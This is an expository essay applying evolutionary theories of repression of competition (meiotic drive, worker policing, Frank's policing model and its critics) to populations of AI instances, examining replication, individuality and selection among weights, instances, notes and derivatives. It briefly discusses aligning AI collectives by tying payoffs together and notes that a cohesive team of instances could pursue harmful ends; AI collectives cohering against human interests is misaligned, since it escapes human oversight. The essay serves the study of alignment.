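# Repression of competition in AI populations and the assumptions that fail there

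## What repression of competition is and why it is applied to AI

Repression of competition is an explanation from evolutionary biology of how a group of competitors comes to work as a unit. The term covers any arrangement that stops members of a group from gaining success at one another's expense. Under such an arrangement, a member can do better only if the whole group does, so natural selection favours traits that help the group. Biologists have used the idea to explain why the genes in a body mostly work together, why honeybee colonies have so little internal conflict and, more speculatively, how human societies grew large. Some researchers now apply the same family of theories to populations of AI systems.

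### Fair meiosis

The clearest case is how animals and plants make eggs and sperm. Most cells in an animal's body carry chromosomes in pairs, one from the mother and one from the father. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm (together, gametes), which carry only one chromosome from each pair. In fair meiosis, each chromosome of a pair has an equal chance of entering any given gamete.

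If a mouse has ten pups, a gene on one chromosome of a pair will reach five of them on average, and so will its counterpart on the other chromosome. The gene could leave more copies by getting into more than half of the gametes, but fair meiosis prevents this. It could also leave more copies by helping the mouse raise more pups, but this helps its counterpart equally. If the mouse raised twelve pups, each would reach six on average. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2003) remarks in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the resulting unity is nearly complete, so people often think of a genome as one thing and forget that it is a collection of genes.

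Meiosis does not always give both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome 17, the t-haplotype, that impairs sperm without it. A male with one copy should pass it to half of his offspring, but *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) puts the actual share at 90 to 100 percent. Biologists call this meiotic drive. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant, yet about 30 percent of mice in some populations carry the t-haplotype. This is how a harmful gene can spread. If it reaches nine in every ten pups, it can cut the litter from ten to eight and still be in about seven of them, compared with five if it reached half of a full litter.

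In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that meiosis is mostly fair because the rest of the genome keeps it so. These other genes share the harm a driving gene does but not the benefit, so a mutation that switches the driver off tends to spread. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority restrains cabals of a few. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this argument for genes that spread by distorting some trait of the organism. In their models a suppressor spreads when suppression harms the organism less than the distortion does, so strong distorters disappear and weak ones survive but do little harm. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80 percent of a male carrier's offspring can be daughters. A gene on a different chromosome silences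 it and restores an even sex ratio.

Presgraves and colleagues think that drive is more common than biologists have supposed, partly because a suppressed driver has no visible effect until someone crosses two separate populations. That fits with Scott and West's view that organisms suffer little from drive. On both accounts, selection has to keep restoring fairness. Zanders and Malik (2015), in *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*, quote the geneticist James Crow, who described Mendelian inheritance as "in constant danger of subversion by cheaters".

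(A chromosome does not want anything, of course. "Cheater" and "selfish" are shorthand for a variant's effect on the number of its own copies, and Frank warns that talk of "interests" can mislead.)

Fitness is an individual's success in leaving descendants, or a gene's in leaving copies, compared with others in the same population. Selection is the change in a population that follows when some variants have higher fitness because of how they differ. Heredity is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents; without it, an advantage is lost when the individual that had it dies. A group is a set of individuals whose success depends on what the others do, like the genes in one mouse or the bees in one hive. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) uses the term "Darwinian population" for entities that vary, reproduce and transmit heritable traits. Groups can also form a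 Darwinian population if they vary, reproduce and pass on their differences.

### Honeybee workers and the germ line

Worker honeybees cannot mate, but they have working ovaries, and unfertilized honeybee eggs develop into males. A worker can therefore produce sons that compete with the queen's sons for a place in the hive. Selection favours this because a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness (roughly, the proportion of genes shared by recent descent) is 0.5 to a son and 0.25 to a brother.

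The other workers' relatedness to the first worker's son, their nephew, is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male. It falls below 0.25, their relatedness to a brother, if she mated with more than two, because most workers are then only half-sisters. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, and with ten the relatedness to a nephew is 0.15. A worker that eats another worker's egg therefore makes room for a brother, a closer relative than the nephew would have been. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, showed by experiment that workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Only about one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son.

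The bees are a weaker example than they seem, though. Frank (2003) points out that egg-eating moves reproduction from the workers to the queen, which has no direct effect on how well the colony runs. Workers that can't expect to have sons might put the saved effort into the colony, but at the time nobody had shown that they do. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, find mechanisms against selfish behaviour at every level of life, but even they accept that some egg-eating may be a by-product of competition among workers.

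The other standard case is the cells of an animal's body. Early in development, many animals set aside a small stock of cells, the germ line, that will produce all their eggs or sperm. The remaining cells, the soma, die with the animal. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the separation comes after only four cell divisions, and if an experimenter removes the germ-line cells, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm.

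Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant line that outcompetes its neighbours can spread through the body, as in cancer. Early separation of the germ line limits this advantage, because a mutant line in the soma can then no longer enter the next generation, however fast it grows. Somatic cells pass on their genes only through their relatives in the germ line, which depend on the whole animal to reproduce.

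Biologists disagree about whether animals evolved the early split for this reason. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared the life cycles of 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that separate the germ line early have more types of cell for a given number of cells, as one would expect if less internal conflict permits more complex bodies. But the correlation comes mainly from animals, and in their reconstruction of ancestry the early split arose only twice, once in animals and once in a group of algae. Two origins are weak evidence for a causal claim, and Howe and colleagues say that greater flexibility in development could be the explanation instead. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* attributes the split to the need to pass on healthy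 mitochondria (the structures that supply cells with energy). It also notes that all plants and many animals, including flatworms, have differentiated tissues without an early germ line.

### History of the idea

Frank finds precursors to the idea outside biology. Adam Smith argued that people who share enough interest in their group's good will unite to oppose members who act against it, and John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" describes rules that people would call fair without knowing their own place in society. Within biology, the idea begins with Leigh, who argued in 1971 and 1977 that fair meiosis ties the success of each gene to that of the whole genome. Meiosis was then the only convincing example, and the idea led to little further work for some years. Richard Alexander, first with Gerald Borgia and then in books of 1979 and 1987, extended the argument to people. He argued that laws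 and customs such as monogamy make chances of reproduction more equal within a society, and that societies with them hold together better in conflicts with their neighbours. In 1987 Leo Buss extended the argument to competition among the cell lineages of animals, which he thought was controlled in part by setting aside the germ line early in development. John Maynard Smith doubted that example because an animal grows from a single cell, so its cells are almost perfectly related and self-restraint is enough to limit competition among them. But in 1988 he stated the general principle that individuality at a higher level requires the suppression of disruptive selection at the level below.

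*Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank 1995) expressed the principle in equations and argued that self-restraint among relatives cannot by itself produce complex societies. By 2003 Frank was calling repression of competition the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, after kin selection, which is the spread of traits that help relatives who carry the same genes.

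### From genes to AI instances

The behaviour of an AI model like those behind today's chatbots comes from a very large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them in many small steps so that the model's output scores better on some measure. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts an existing model to a task or a manner of behaving. It is part of what developers call post-training, and the second International AI Safety Report (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training techniques.

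Deploying a model means putting it to work for users. Each running copy, with its own conversation or task, is an instance, and many instances can run on one set of weights at once. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware can start more. For some models, this includes people outside the developer, because the developer has released the weights to the public. The US agency NTIA calls certain powerful models of this kind "open foundation models".

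Developers now run many AI instances on a single job, and a team of instances faces some of the problems of any group. Its members may share a computing budget, or receive credit for work that others did. More capable agents do not necessarily reduce these problems. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a game in which seven agents running on small language models compete for a limited resource. More sophisticated agents made the group better or worse off depending on the ratio of capacity to population. The paper also cites a run of the same game with larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which did worse than the small ones. One game with a few players is weak evidence about AI teams in general, but it is a reason not to assume that more intelligent agents will cooperate.

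The usual remedy is alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. The methods for doing this and for checking whether it has worked are both imperfect. Repression of competition is attractive because it might produce aligned members without requiring good motives. A chromosome has no motives, but it contributes to the organism because, under fair meiosis, variants that do anything else leave no extra copies. In *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011), Frank describes the effect as a greater correlation among the payoffs that group members receive. The idea is that if a designer could tie the payoffs of AI instances together in the same way, the instances would come to work for the collective, and nobody would have to find out their real motives.

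An older proposal shows how unusual that promise is. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines software copies of human minds that form a "superorganism", each willing to be deleted for shared aims. Its operators save one copy in a known state, test its loyalties exhaustively, duplicate it as often as they need and delete each duplicate before experience can change its values. The duplicates cooperate because they have the same motives, so the scheme depends on the motives of the saved copy. Such a superorganism is more like Maynard Smith's animal, whose cells are nearly identical, than like a hive in which workers eat each other's eggs.

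Biologists and AI researchers have begun to connect the two subjects. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses AI collectives alongside the major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units merged into a new kind of individual. It includes the suppression or channelling of conflict among the trends that those transitions started. Eörs Szathmáry, who wrote a broad survey of the transitions with Maynard Smith in 1995, co-wrote *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a paper on AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

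Even if the biology carried over perfectly to AI, repressing competition would align members with their group, not necessarily with humans. In Alexander's theory, societies that limit competition among their own members become more formidable in war. A team of AI instances without internal rivalry could likewise be very effective at doing something harmful.

Whether the biology carries over at all depends on four questions.

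1. Do AI instances replicate at different rates? A driving chromosome spreads because it leaves more copies than its partner. If no variant among the instances can do that, there is no competition of the biological kind to repress.
2. Where does selection act? It might act during training, among instances already at work, or among the commercial products that companies sell and withdraw, and the competitors are different in each case.
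3. Does a collective of instances have a fitness? The success of a mouse's genome is a matter of counting pups. For a team of instances it is not obvious what to count, or whether successful teams give rise to further teams that resemble them.
4. What changes when the equalizer, the party that makes members' success equal, is an outside designer? Genes suppress drivers, and workers eat eggs, in populations where selection acts on the suppressors and the egg-eaters too. A company that sets the rules for its models is not a member of the population it regulates. (Hosts that control the microbes living inside them are perhaps the nearest biological parallel.)

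## Frank's model and the conditions it depends on

All four questions go back to a mathematical model that Frank published in 1995 and reworked in 1996 and 2003. The model is short enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which assumptions about a population it depends on.

### Competition without policing

Frank's model describes a population divided into many separate groups, each with its own supply of some resource. Frank recalls in Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019) that he came to the problem through parasites. Parasites in the same host damage it by competing for its resources, and he wanted to know how such a group could become a unit when its members are not close relatives.

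Each member has a heritable trait called competitiveness, z, which is its tendency to take a larger share of the group's resources at the group's expense. If z̄ is the average of z in the group, a member's fitness is

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄)

The first factor is the member's share. A member twice as competitive as the average gets twice the average share. The second factor is the group's productivity, which falls from 1 to 0 as average competitiveness rises from 0 to 1.

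In a group of ten unrelated members, each with z = 0.2, every member has a fitness of 0.8. If one member goes up to 0.4, the group average rises to 0.22 and productivity falls to 0.78. That member's fitness rises to 1.42, because its share is 1.82 times the average, while the fitness of the other nine drops to 0.71. Competing raises a member's own fitness even though the group produces less, so competitiveness will spread. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from using more of it.

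How far the escalation goes depends on relatedness, r. For the bees, relatedness was between two individuals, but here it is between a member and its whole group. If a member's competitiveness is higher than usual by a small amount x, its group's average will be higher by rx, because the member is part of the group and the others may resemble it. In a group of four full siblings, the member makes up a quarter of the average and the other three each resemble it by one half, so r = 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625.

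It follows that r is never zero. In a group of N unrelated members it is 1/N, which Frank (1996) explains in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* because readers often assume that a randomly assembled group has no relatedness. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* also allows for resemblance that isn't genetic, which can arise when members choose partners like themselves or when an outside force makes them behave alike.

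The escalation stops at the level, z*, where a member can no longer gain by being slightly more or slightly less competitive than everyone else. A small increase in z has two effects on w. It raises the member's share, which adds (1 − z̄)/z̄ to fitness per unit of z. It also raises the group average by r per unit, which costs the member rz/z̄². At z* every member has the same competitiveness, so z and z̄ both equal z*, and the two effects cancel:

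(1 − z*)/z* − r/z* = 0, which gives z* = 1 − r

This applies Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads when its benefit to others, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds its cost to the helper. The cost of restraint is the share a member gives up, and the benefit is what all members gain when the group is less competitive. Biologists had known the rule since 1964, but *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (2011) remarks that nobody had used it successfully to solve problems of this kind. The solution was to calculate the cost and the benefit as derivatives of the fitness equation.

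For the ten unrelated members, z* is 0.9. Each has a fitness of 0.1, a tenth of what it would have if nobody competed, but no member can do better by changing only its own competitiveness. Its fitness would fall to 0.099 if it either cut its competitiveness to 0.8 or raised it to 1. In a group of perfect copies, r is 1 and nobody competes. In general, fitness at the resting point is 1 − z*, which equals r.

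Comparing selection within and between groups gives the same answer. The Price equation is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) applies it to groups by treating competition inside a group as a kind of imperfect transmission, since it changes the mix of traits that the group passes on. In the model above, a proportion r of the variation in competitiveness lies between groups, where selection lowers z because competitive groups produce less. The remaining 1 − r lies within groups, where selection raises z. The two forces are equal when r = (1 − r)(1 − z)/z, which again gives z = 1 − r.

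The comparison also shows that timing matters. If selection acts within groups many times for each time it acts between them, the more competitive members spread even if they harm the group. Cancer is an extreme case. Frank points out that selection among cell lines is fast enough for a tumour to spread within one lifetime, although its cells usually die with the body.

### Adding policing

Relatedness alone, then, gives cooperation only among near-copies. Frank's addition in 1995 was a second heritable trait, a, which is the amount a member invests in policing its group. The group's average investment, ā, is the degree to which competition in the group is repressed. In the 2003 version, fitness becomes

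w = (1 − ca)[ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄][1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first factor is what a member has left after subtracting the cost of its policing, c per unit. The second is its share of the resource. A fraction ā of the resource is divided equally among all members, and they compete for the rest as before. The third is the group's productivity, which is now reduced only by the fraction of competitiveness that policing fails to repress. (The 1995 and 1996 versions subtract the cost in a slightly different place, with the same consequences.) If nobody polices, the equation reduces to the earlier one.

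Because of the third factor, policing here benefits the group directly, unlike egg-eating among honeybees, for which Frank has a separate model.

Policing has to start somewhere. Suppose that nobody polices and competitiveness has settled at 1 − r, so that everyone has a fitness of r. A rare mutant appears that invests an amount δ in policing. Other members of its group carry the mutation to the extent that they are related to it, so the group's average policing is rδ. The mutant is as competitive as its neighbours and gets an average share, which makes the second factor 1. Its fitness is

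(1 − cδ)[1 − (1 − rδ)(1 − r)]

The square bracket multiplies out to r[1 + δ(1 − r)]. The mutant therefore beats the baseline of r if

(1 − cδ)[1 + δ(1 − r)] > 1

When δ is small, the term in δ² is negligible and the condition becomes 1 − r > c, or

r < 1 − c

Policing spreads when relatedness is low. This is surprising because cooperation through self-restraint requires high relatedness, and individuals that police also give up some of their own fitness to benefit the group.

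In a group of twenty unrelated members, r is 0.05. Without policing, competitiveness is 0.95 and every member has a fitness of 0.05. Suppose one mutant polices fully (δ = 1), which lowers its fitness by a tenth (c = 0.1). It represses only a twentieth of the competition, but this nearly doubles the group's productivity, from 0.05 to 0.0975. Even after the reduction, the mutant's fitness is about 0.088, well above 0.05, so policing spreads.

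Now let r be 0.95, as in a group of near-copies. Self-restraint has already reduced competitiveness to 0.05, so fitness without policing is 0.95. Policing could recover at most the missing 0.05, but the mutant gives up a tenth of its fitness to police. Its fitness ends up at about 0.898, below 0.95, so policing does not spread.

### After policing has spread

If the condition holds, selection keeps raising a until policing is complete. In the simplest version of the model, members also become more competitive. Selection favours more competition because it does no direct harm to the member that competes and policing makes most of it ineffective. Competitiveness, z, therefore rises towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], which is about 21 for the twenty unrelated members. Without policing, any z above 1 would make the group's productivity negative.

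Frank compares such members to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. Policing of this kind removes the effect of the disposition to compete but leaves the disposition itself stronger than before. If the policing then failed, the group would be worse off than one that had never been policed.

The result is less extreme if competing itself lowers a member's fitness. Frank adds a term for this to the first factor, and it applies to all of a member's competitiveness, including the part that policing makes useless. As policing rises from zero, competitiveness often rises too, because some of it goes into evading policing. Once policing is strong, most competitiveness is wasted and it declines. With this term in the model, intermediate levels of both competitiveness and policing are common.

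Members also differ in resources. If a member's resources exceed the average by some amount, its investment in policing exceeds the average by that amount divided by c. In Frank's example with c = 0.1, half of each group has 7.5 percent more than the average and half has 7.5 percent less. The richer half does twice the average amount of policing and the poorer half does none. Small differences in resources are therefore enough for the richer members to take over policing, although they still belong to the group and still use their own resources to police it.

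The policing described so far improves the group at once. Punishment often does not, and then a member that cooperates but leaves the punishing to others does better than its neighbours who punish. Theorists call this second-order defection. Frank's 2003 paper has a two-period model in which cooperators can expel selfish members after the first period and live in a better group during the second. Expulsion starts to spread when c < K(d − r)/(1 − d), where c is the cost of expelling, d is the cost of cooperating, and K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With d = 0.5 and K = 1, the highest cost at which expulsion can spread is 0.8 if r is 0.1, but only 0.2 if r is 0.4. Low relatedness again makes enforcement easier, but the free-rider problem remains because a punisher recovers only part of the benefit it creates, in proportion to r.

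### Objections from biologists

The most damaging criticism concerns the fitness lost through policing. In the equation, an individual that polices loses a fraction c of its fitness, so it loses very little when competition has ruined the group and its fitness is already tiny. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) relax this assumption first in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, and find that selection then favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

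The effect appears in Frank's equation if policing takes a fixed 0.1 from the mutant instead of a tenth of what it has. Policing then spreads only if r(1 − r) is greater than 0.1, so r must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. The table gives the fitness of a rare mutant that polices fully.

| Relatedness | Fitness without policing | Mutant that pays a tenth of its fitness | Mutant that pays a fixed 0.1 |
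|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.088 | below zero |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.650 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.898 |

The twenty unrelated members, Frank's best case, can no longer sustain any policing. Which version is right depends on the kind of policing. An animal that spends a tenth of its time on patrol loses a tenth of the food it could have eaten, which is almost nothing on a bare pasture. But the risk of injury in a fight is the same on a bare pasture as on a rich one.

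El Mouden and colleagues also question whether policing can repair everything. In Frank's equation, a fully policed group of fierce competitors is as productive as a group in which nobody wants to compete. If competition still does some damage under full policing, full policing does not evolve. Policing is also harder to evolve in large groups. Competition among relatives has the same effect, because those who police benefit less from their group's gain if it comes at the expense of their own kin. But selection maintains established policing under some conditions in which policing could not have started, so whether a group polices can depend on its history as well as its present conditions.

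Frank's method finds the equilibrium without tracing how the population reaches it. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, follow the genes instead. They model two variants of a gene for competitiveness and two of a gene for policing, in families of full siblings or half-siblings that compete within the family and later mate at random. In large families, r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Without policing, competitiveness settles at 1/2 and 3/4 respectively, as Frank's formula predicts, and policing can begin only when r < 1 − c.

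They disagree with Frank about why. Their results show that higher relatedness makes policing easier to evolve if the level of competition, z, stays fixed. In a population without policing, a policing mutant of small effect spreads if rz > c(1 − z). With z fixed at 0.5 and c at 0.1, this requires r to be above 0.1, so policing would fail among the twenty unrelated members and succeed among the near-copies, the reverse of the two cases above. Frank's condition gives the opposite result because he first lets competitiveness settle at 1 − r. Low relatedness then makes groups so competitive that policing is favored even when it is poorly rewarded.

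Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves by kin selection, as altruism does, and "does not offer a new class of evolutionary explanation". Frank treats it as a separate force. They disagree partly about labels, because Frank's equations also contain relatedness (r) and require policing to benefit the police and their relatives. But Brandvain and Wade are right that low relatedness helps policing evolve only indirectly, where selection has already had time to make group members highly competitive.

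Time is also a problem for the rest of the model. Brandvain and Wade estimate that a population needs roughly 1/μ² generations to reach Frank's optimum, where μ is the mutation rate. If useful mutations arose at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation, that would be ten billion generations. Progress is slow because competitiveness and policing depend on each other, so their mutations have to arise in the right order. A policing mutation will be lost if it appears before competition is fierce enough. In the meantime, a population can settle into a stable mixture of police and "civilians" who share the benefits of policing without contributing to it, or of fierce and milder competitors. Brandvain and Wade doubt that many species last long enough to reach the optimum.

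Frank acknowledged some of this in his 2003 paper. He assumed that the two traits vary independently and that mutations are small, and warned that otherwise the analysis may not fully describe the course of evolution. The field evidence does not settle the matter either. Wasps and bees tend to police most where relatedness is lowest, but they do so by eating eggs, and the difference in a worker's relatedness to brothers and nephews is enough to explain that. Even for this kind of policing, *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) calls the precise conditions for its evolution "still unclear".

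The critics dispute how easily policing arises and how far it goes, but none disputes that equal success inside a group ties each member's gains to the group's.

### The assumptions

In Frank's explanation, competitors become a cooperative group because some of them come to police the rest. This explanation holds only if six things are true of the population.

1. Members replicate at different rates. If every member leaves the same number of descendants or copies whatever it does, competitiveness brings no advantage and policing has nothing to repress.

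2. The differences are inherited. Both z and a have to pass from a member to its descendants or copies, or success would not change their averages in the population.

3. Members' success depends on a group success that differs between groups. This is the last factor in the equation. Without it, members that cannot outdo their neighbours have no other way to gain, and policing produces equality without cooperation. Groups also have to succeed or fail often enough to keep up with selection inside them.

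4. Relatedness is well below one. Near-copies restrain themselves, and policing them costs more than it recovers. (Identical copies of an AI model are an obvious candidate for this exception.)

5. The equalizer is a member that pays a cost and is itself selected. The condition r < 1 − c describes when policing spreads among those who do it. It does not apply to an equalizer outside the group, such as a host that domesticates its microbes or a designer who fixes the level of policing.

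6. Behaviour changes through selection over generations. The resting point z* = 1 − r is where selection ends up if it has long enough. Frank thinks that people who pursue their own interest by trial and error may often arrive at similar behaviour, so the process need not be genetic. But if something else sets the level of competition, r < 1 − c no longer follows, and the condition for a fixed level, rz > c(1 − z), is the better guide.

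## What counts as replication when an AI system is copied

The first two assumptions on that list are that members replicate at different rates and that they pass on the differences. A large number of copies does not by itself satisfy either assumption, although AI systems seem to satisfy both because they are easy to copy.

Copying means producing something with the same content as an original. A backup of a weights file is a copy even if nobody ever opens it. Replication is copying in which the copies can themselves be copied, so that the content forms a line of descent. Reproduction means making a new individual, so it depends on what counts as an individual. Selection requires differential replication, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. If a company makes a million copies of one file, there is a lot of replication, but it isn't differential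 because there is only one variant.

A similar case occurs in ciliates, which are single-celled organisms. The small structures at the base of each cilium replicate and affect the shape of the cell, but Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, saw no evidence that genetic differences make some of them replicate faster than others in the same cell. He concluded that selection on their differences must act through the success of the whole organism.

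### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin's paper also contains what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection. A population evolves by natural selection while three things are true of it:

1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
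3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations, which means that fitness is heritable.

These conditions do not specify how inheritance works, so traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

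Lewontin describes an experiment in which a mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and some of the copies were mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Similarly, two versions of an AI model might spread equally well until computing becomes more expensive and users move to the version that needs less of it.

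### The problem of counting individuals

All three conditions apply to individuals, and it is not obvious what counts as an individual among AI systems. Botanists have had the same difficulty with plants for centuries. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI, compares AI systems with Pando, a clone of quaking aspen in Utah made up of about 47,000 trees with a shared root system and nearly identical genes. Each tree could count as an individual, since felling one leaves the others standing, but so could the whole clone, which at 6,600 tons is by some estimates the largest organism on Earth.

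A botanist would call each tree a ramet and everything grown from one seed a genet. Harper (1974) pointed out in *Demography of Plants* that births and deaths can occur at either level. Harper counted the ramets but treated the genet as the individual. A genet's size next year is its size this year, plus the ramets born, minus those that died. Growth then serves as a measure of fitness because larger genets usually produce more seeds.

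The genet view works badly for plants that never produce seeds. All the *Hydrilla verticillata* in Florida is female, so its fitness would be zero. Yet it spreads by buds and tubers and clogs waterways across the state. A botanist who counts ramets would call it extremely fit.

*Plant individuality* (Clarke 2012) argues that the choice between the two counts matters because they can lead to different predictions about evolution. Clarke proposes looking for heritable differences in success and counting at the level where they occur. Biologists studying the evolution of pigs don't count pig cells, because the separate germ line keeps mutations in the rest of the body out of the next generation. Plants have no such barrier, so a mutation in a branch can reach a flower or a runner and pass into new plants.

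Clarke turns this into four questions about any collection of living things. Do its parts have heritable, non-genetic differences in fitness? Do they differ genetically? Do the genetic differences affect how well the parts do? Do the parts pass those differences on in the long term? A mechanism that makes one of the answers "no" gives the collection some claim to be an individual. Individuality can be a matter of degree and can exist at several levels at once.

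One such mechanism is repression of competition. In some clonal plants, connected ramets share nutrients so that struggling ones receive more, which reduces differences in success regardless of their genes. The connected group then behaves more like one individual. In goldenrods, sister ramets compete for nutrients from their parent and the larger ones get more, which increases those differences. What to count therefore depends both on whether units are connected and on how they divide the resources that flow between them.

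Other purposes may need other criteria. In *Plant Individuality*, Yilmaz and Dupré propose one based on physiology, such as the systems that coordinate hormones and the movement of resources. Criteria for AI may also depend on the purpose. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI "self": the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character and the whole system around a model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes which self a system has from how many times that self is realized, so two systems could share a self and still be two candidates for moral concern. Both works are about minds and welfare. For selection, the narrower question is which units leave successors at different rates because of differences the successors inherit.

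### Weights, instances, notes and derivatives

The weights file is the part of an AI system that most resembles a gene. Its copies are exact, each can be copied as well as the original, and different models have different files. But the number of files is a poor measure of a model's success, because one file on a server can run thousands of instances while another sits on a disk as a backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and so cause some replicators to be copied more than others. A file on a disk is not an interactor by this definition. Because exact copying also produces no new variants, selection among files can only act on existing models until someone trains a new one.

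A running instance interacts with the world but normally has no offspring. When a developer needs another instance, a server starts one from the weights file, and the earlier instances contribute nothing to it. Anything an instance learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. In this respect, instances are like the cells of a pig's body, and the weights file is like its germ line. If a customer orders ten more instances because one did its job well, the ten will resemble that one no more than they resemble any other instance of the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the same gap between instances in a different debate. Its main objection to treating all instances with the same character as one mind is that they have no psychological connections to one another.

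Two instances with the same weights can differ in a lasting way if each keeps notes on what has worked and its successor reads them at the start. Something similar happens in the Norfolk Island pine, where cuttings from upright shoots grow upright and cuttings from side branches of the same tree grow sideways. Notes can also pass on what an instance learned during its work. In its announcement of the paper on evolvable AI by Müller and colleagues, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research mentions such inheritance of acquired traits as a difference between evolvable AI and living things.

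Notes that AI instances leave for their successors form a line of descent only if each successor gets the notes of a particular predecessor. If all instances read and write one shared file, they do not differ in the notes they inherit. The same applies to a prompt (the instructions an instance receives at the start) when the company running the service gives every instance the same one. Prompts then vary between products, so the product is the unit to examine.

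Notes can also remain in use after the weights are replaced, since a company may move an agent to a newer model and keep its files. *This Is So Claude!* describes a view on which a change of model ends the old instance even if the user's conversation continues. The break matters less for heredity, because a habit recorded in the notes has survived if the new model reads them and behaves as the old one did. *The Pando Problem* suggests that a whole character could probably move to a different model, given enough data to fine-tune it. The character would then have replicated without any of the original weights being copied.

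A fine-tuned derivative comes closest to an offspring in the ordinary sense. It has its own weights file, similar but not identical to the parent's, and anyone who has the file can copy it or fine-tune it again. If those differences lead some derivatives to leave more copies or derivatives of their own, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Reproduction without variation would not meet them. Clarke mentions the Wollemi pine, which reproduces sexually but has such a small population that its trees are about as alike as clones. A hundred derivatives made with the same data and settings might also be nearly identical.

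It can still be unclear whether a derivative is a new individual or the old one at a later stage. If a company updates its model and withdraws the previous version, it may be natural to regard the whole series as one individual, as *The Pando Problem* notes. If both versions stay in use, they can compete. Clarke's test separates these cases, but a rule based on how the new unit arose would not. Gorelick (2012), in *Mitosis circumscribes individuals; sex creates new individuals*, defends such a rule for living things. The nearest equivalent of sex in AI is merging the weights of two models, which is uncommon. As with *Hydrilla*, a strict version of the rule would therefore treat nearly every copy and derivative of a model as one individual with no offspring, however widely it spread.

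### The Price equation

The Price equation puts numbers on the difference between leaving many successors and passing something on to them. It gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value of the trait, w is its fitness (the number of its successors), and a bar marks the population average. In Frank's model z was competitiveness, but here it can be any trait. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. Dividing it by average fitness gives the part of the change due to selection. The second term is the part due to imperfect transmission. In it, Δz is the difference in z between an individual and the average of its successors, and E is the average over all individuals, each weighted by its number of successors.

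Suppose an operator runs 1,000 instances with identical weights, half of them busy and half idle. The operator replaces each busy instance with three successors and each idle one with one. The next generation has 2,000 instances, so w̄ is 2.

A trait fixed by the weights, such as a tendency to give long answers, does not evolve, even though the busy instances left three times as many successors as the idle ones. All 1,000 instances have the trait to the same degree, so it has no covariance with the number of successors, and the selection term is zero. The successors have the same weights, so the transmission term is zero too.

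Suppose the busy half carry a habit in their notes, such as checking each answer twice, and the idle half do not. Let z be 1 with the habit and 0 without it, so z̄ is 0.5. The average of wz is 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5. Subtracting w̄z̄ = 2 × 0.5 = 1 leaves a covariance of 0.5, and dividing by w̄ gives 0.25. If successors inherit the notes, the transmission term is zero and the share with the habit rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same share, since 1,500 of the 2,000 successors come from instances with the habit.

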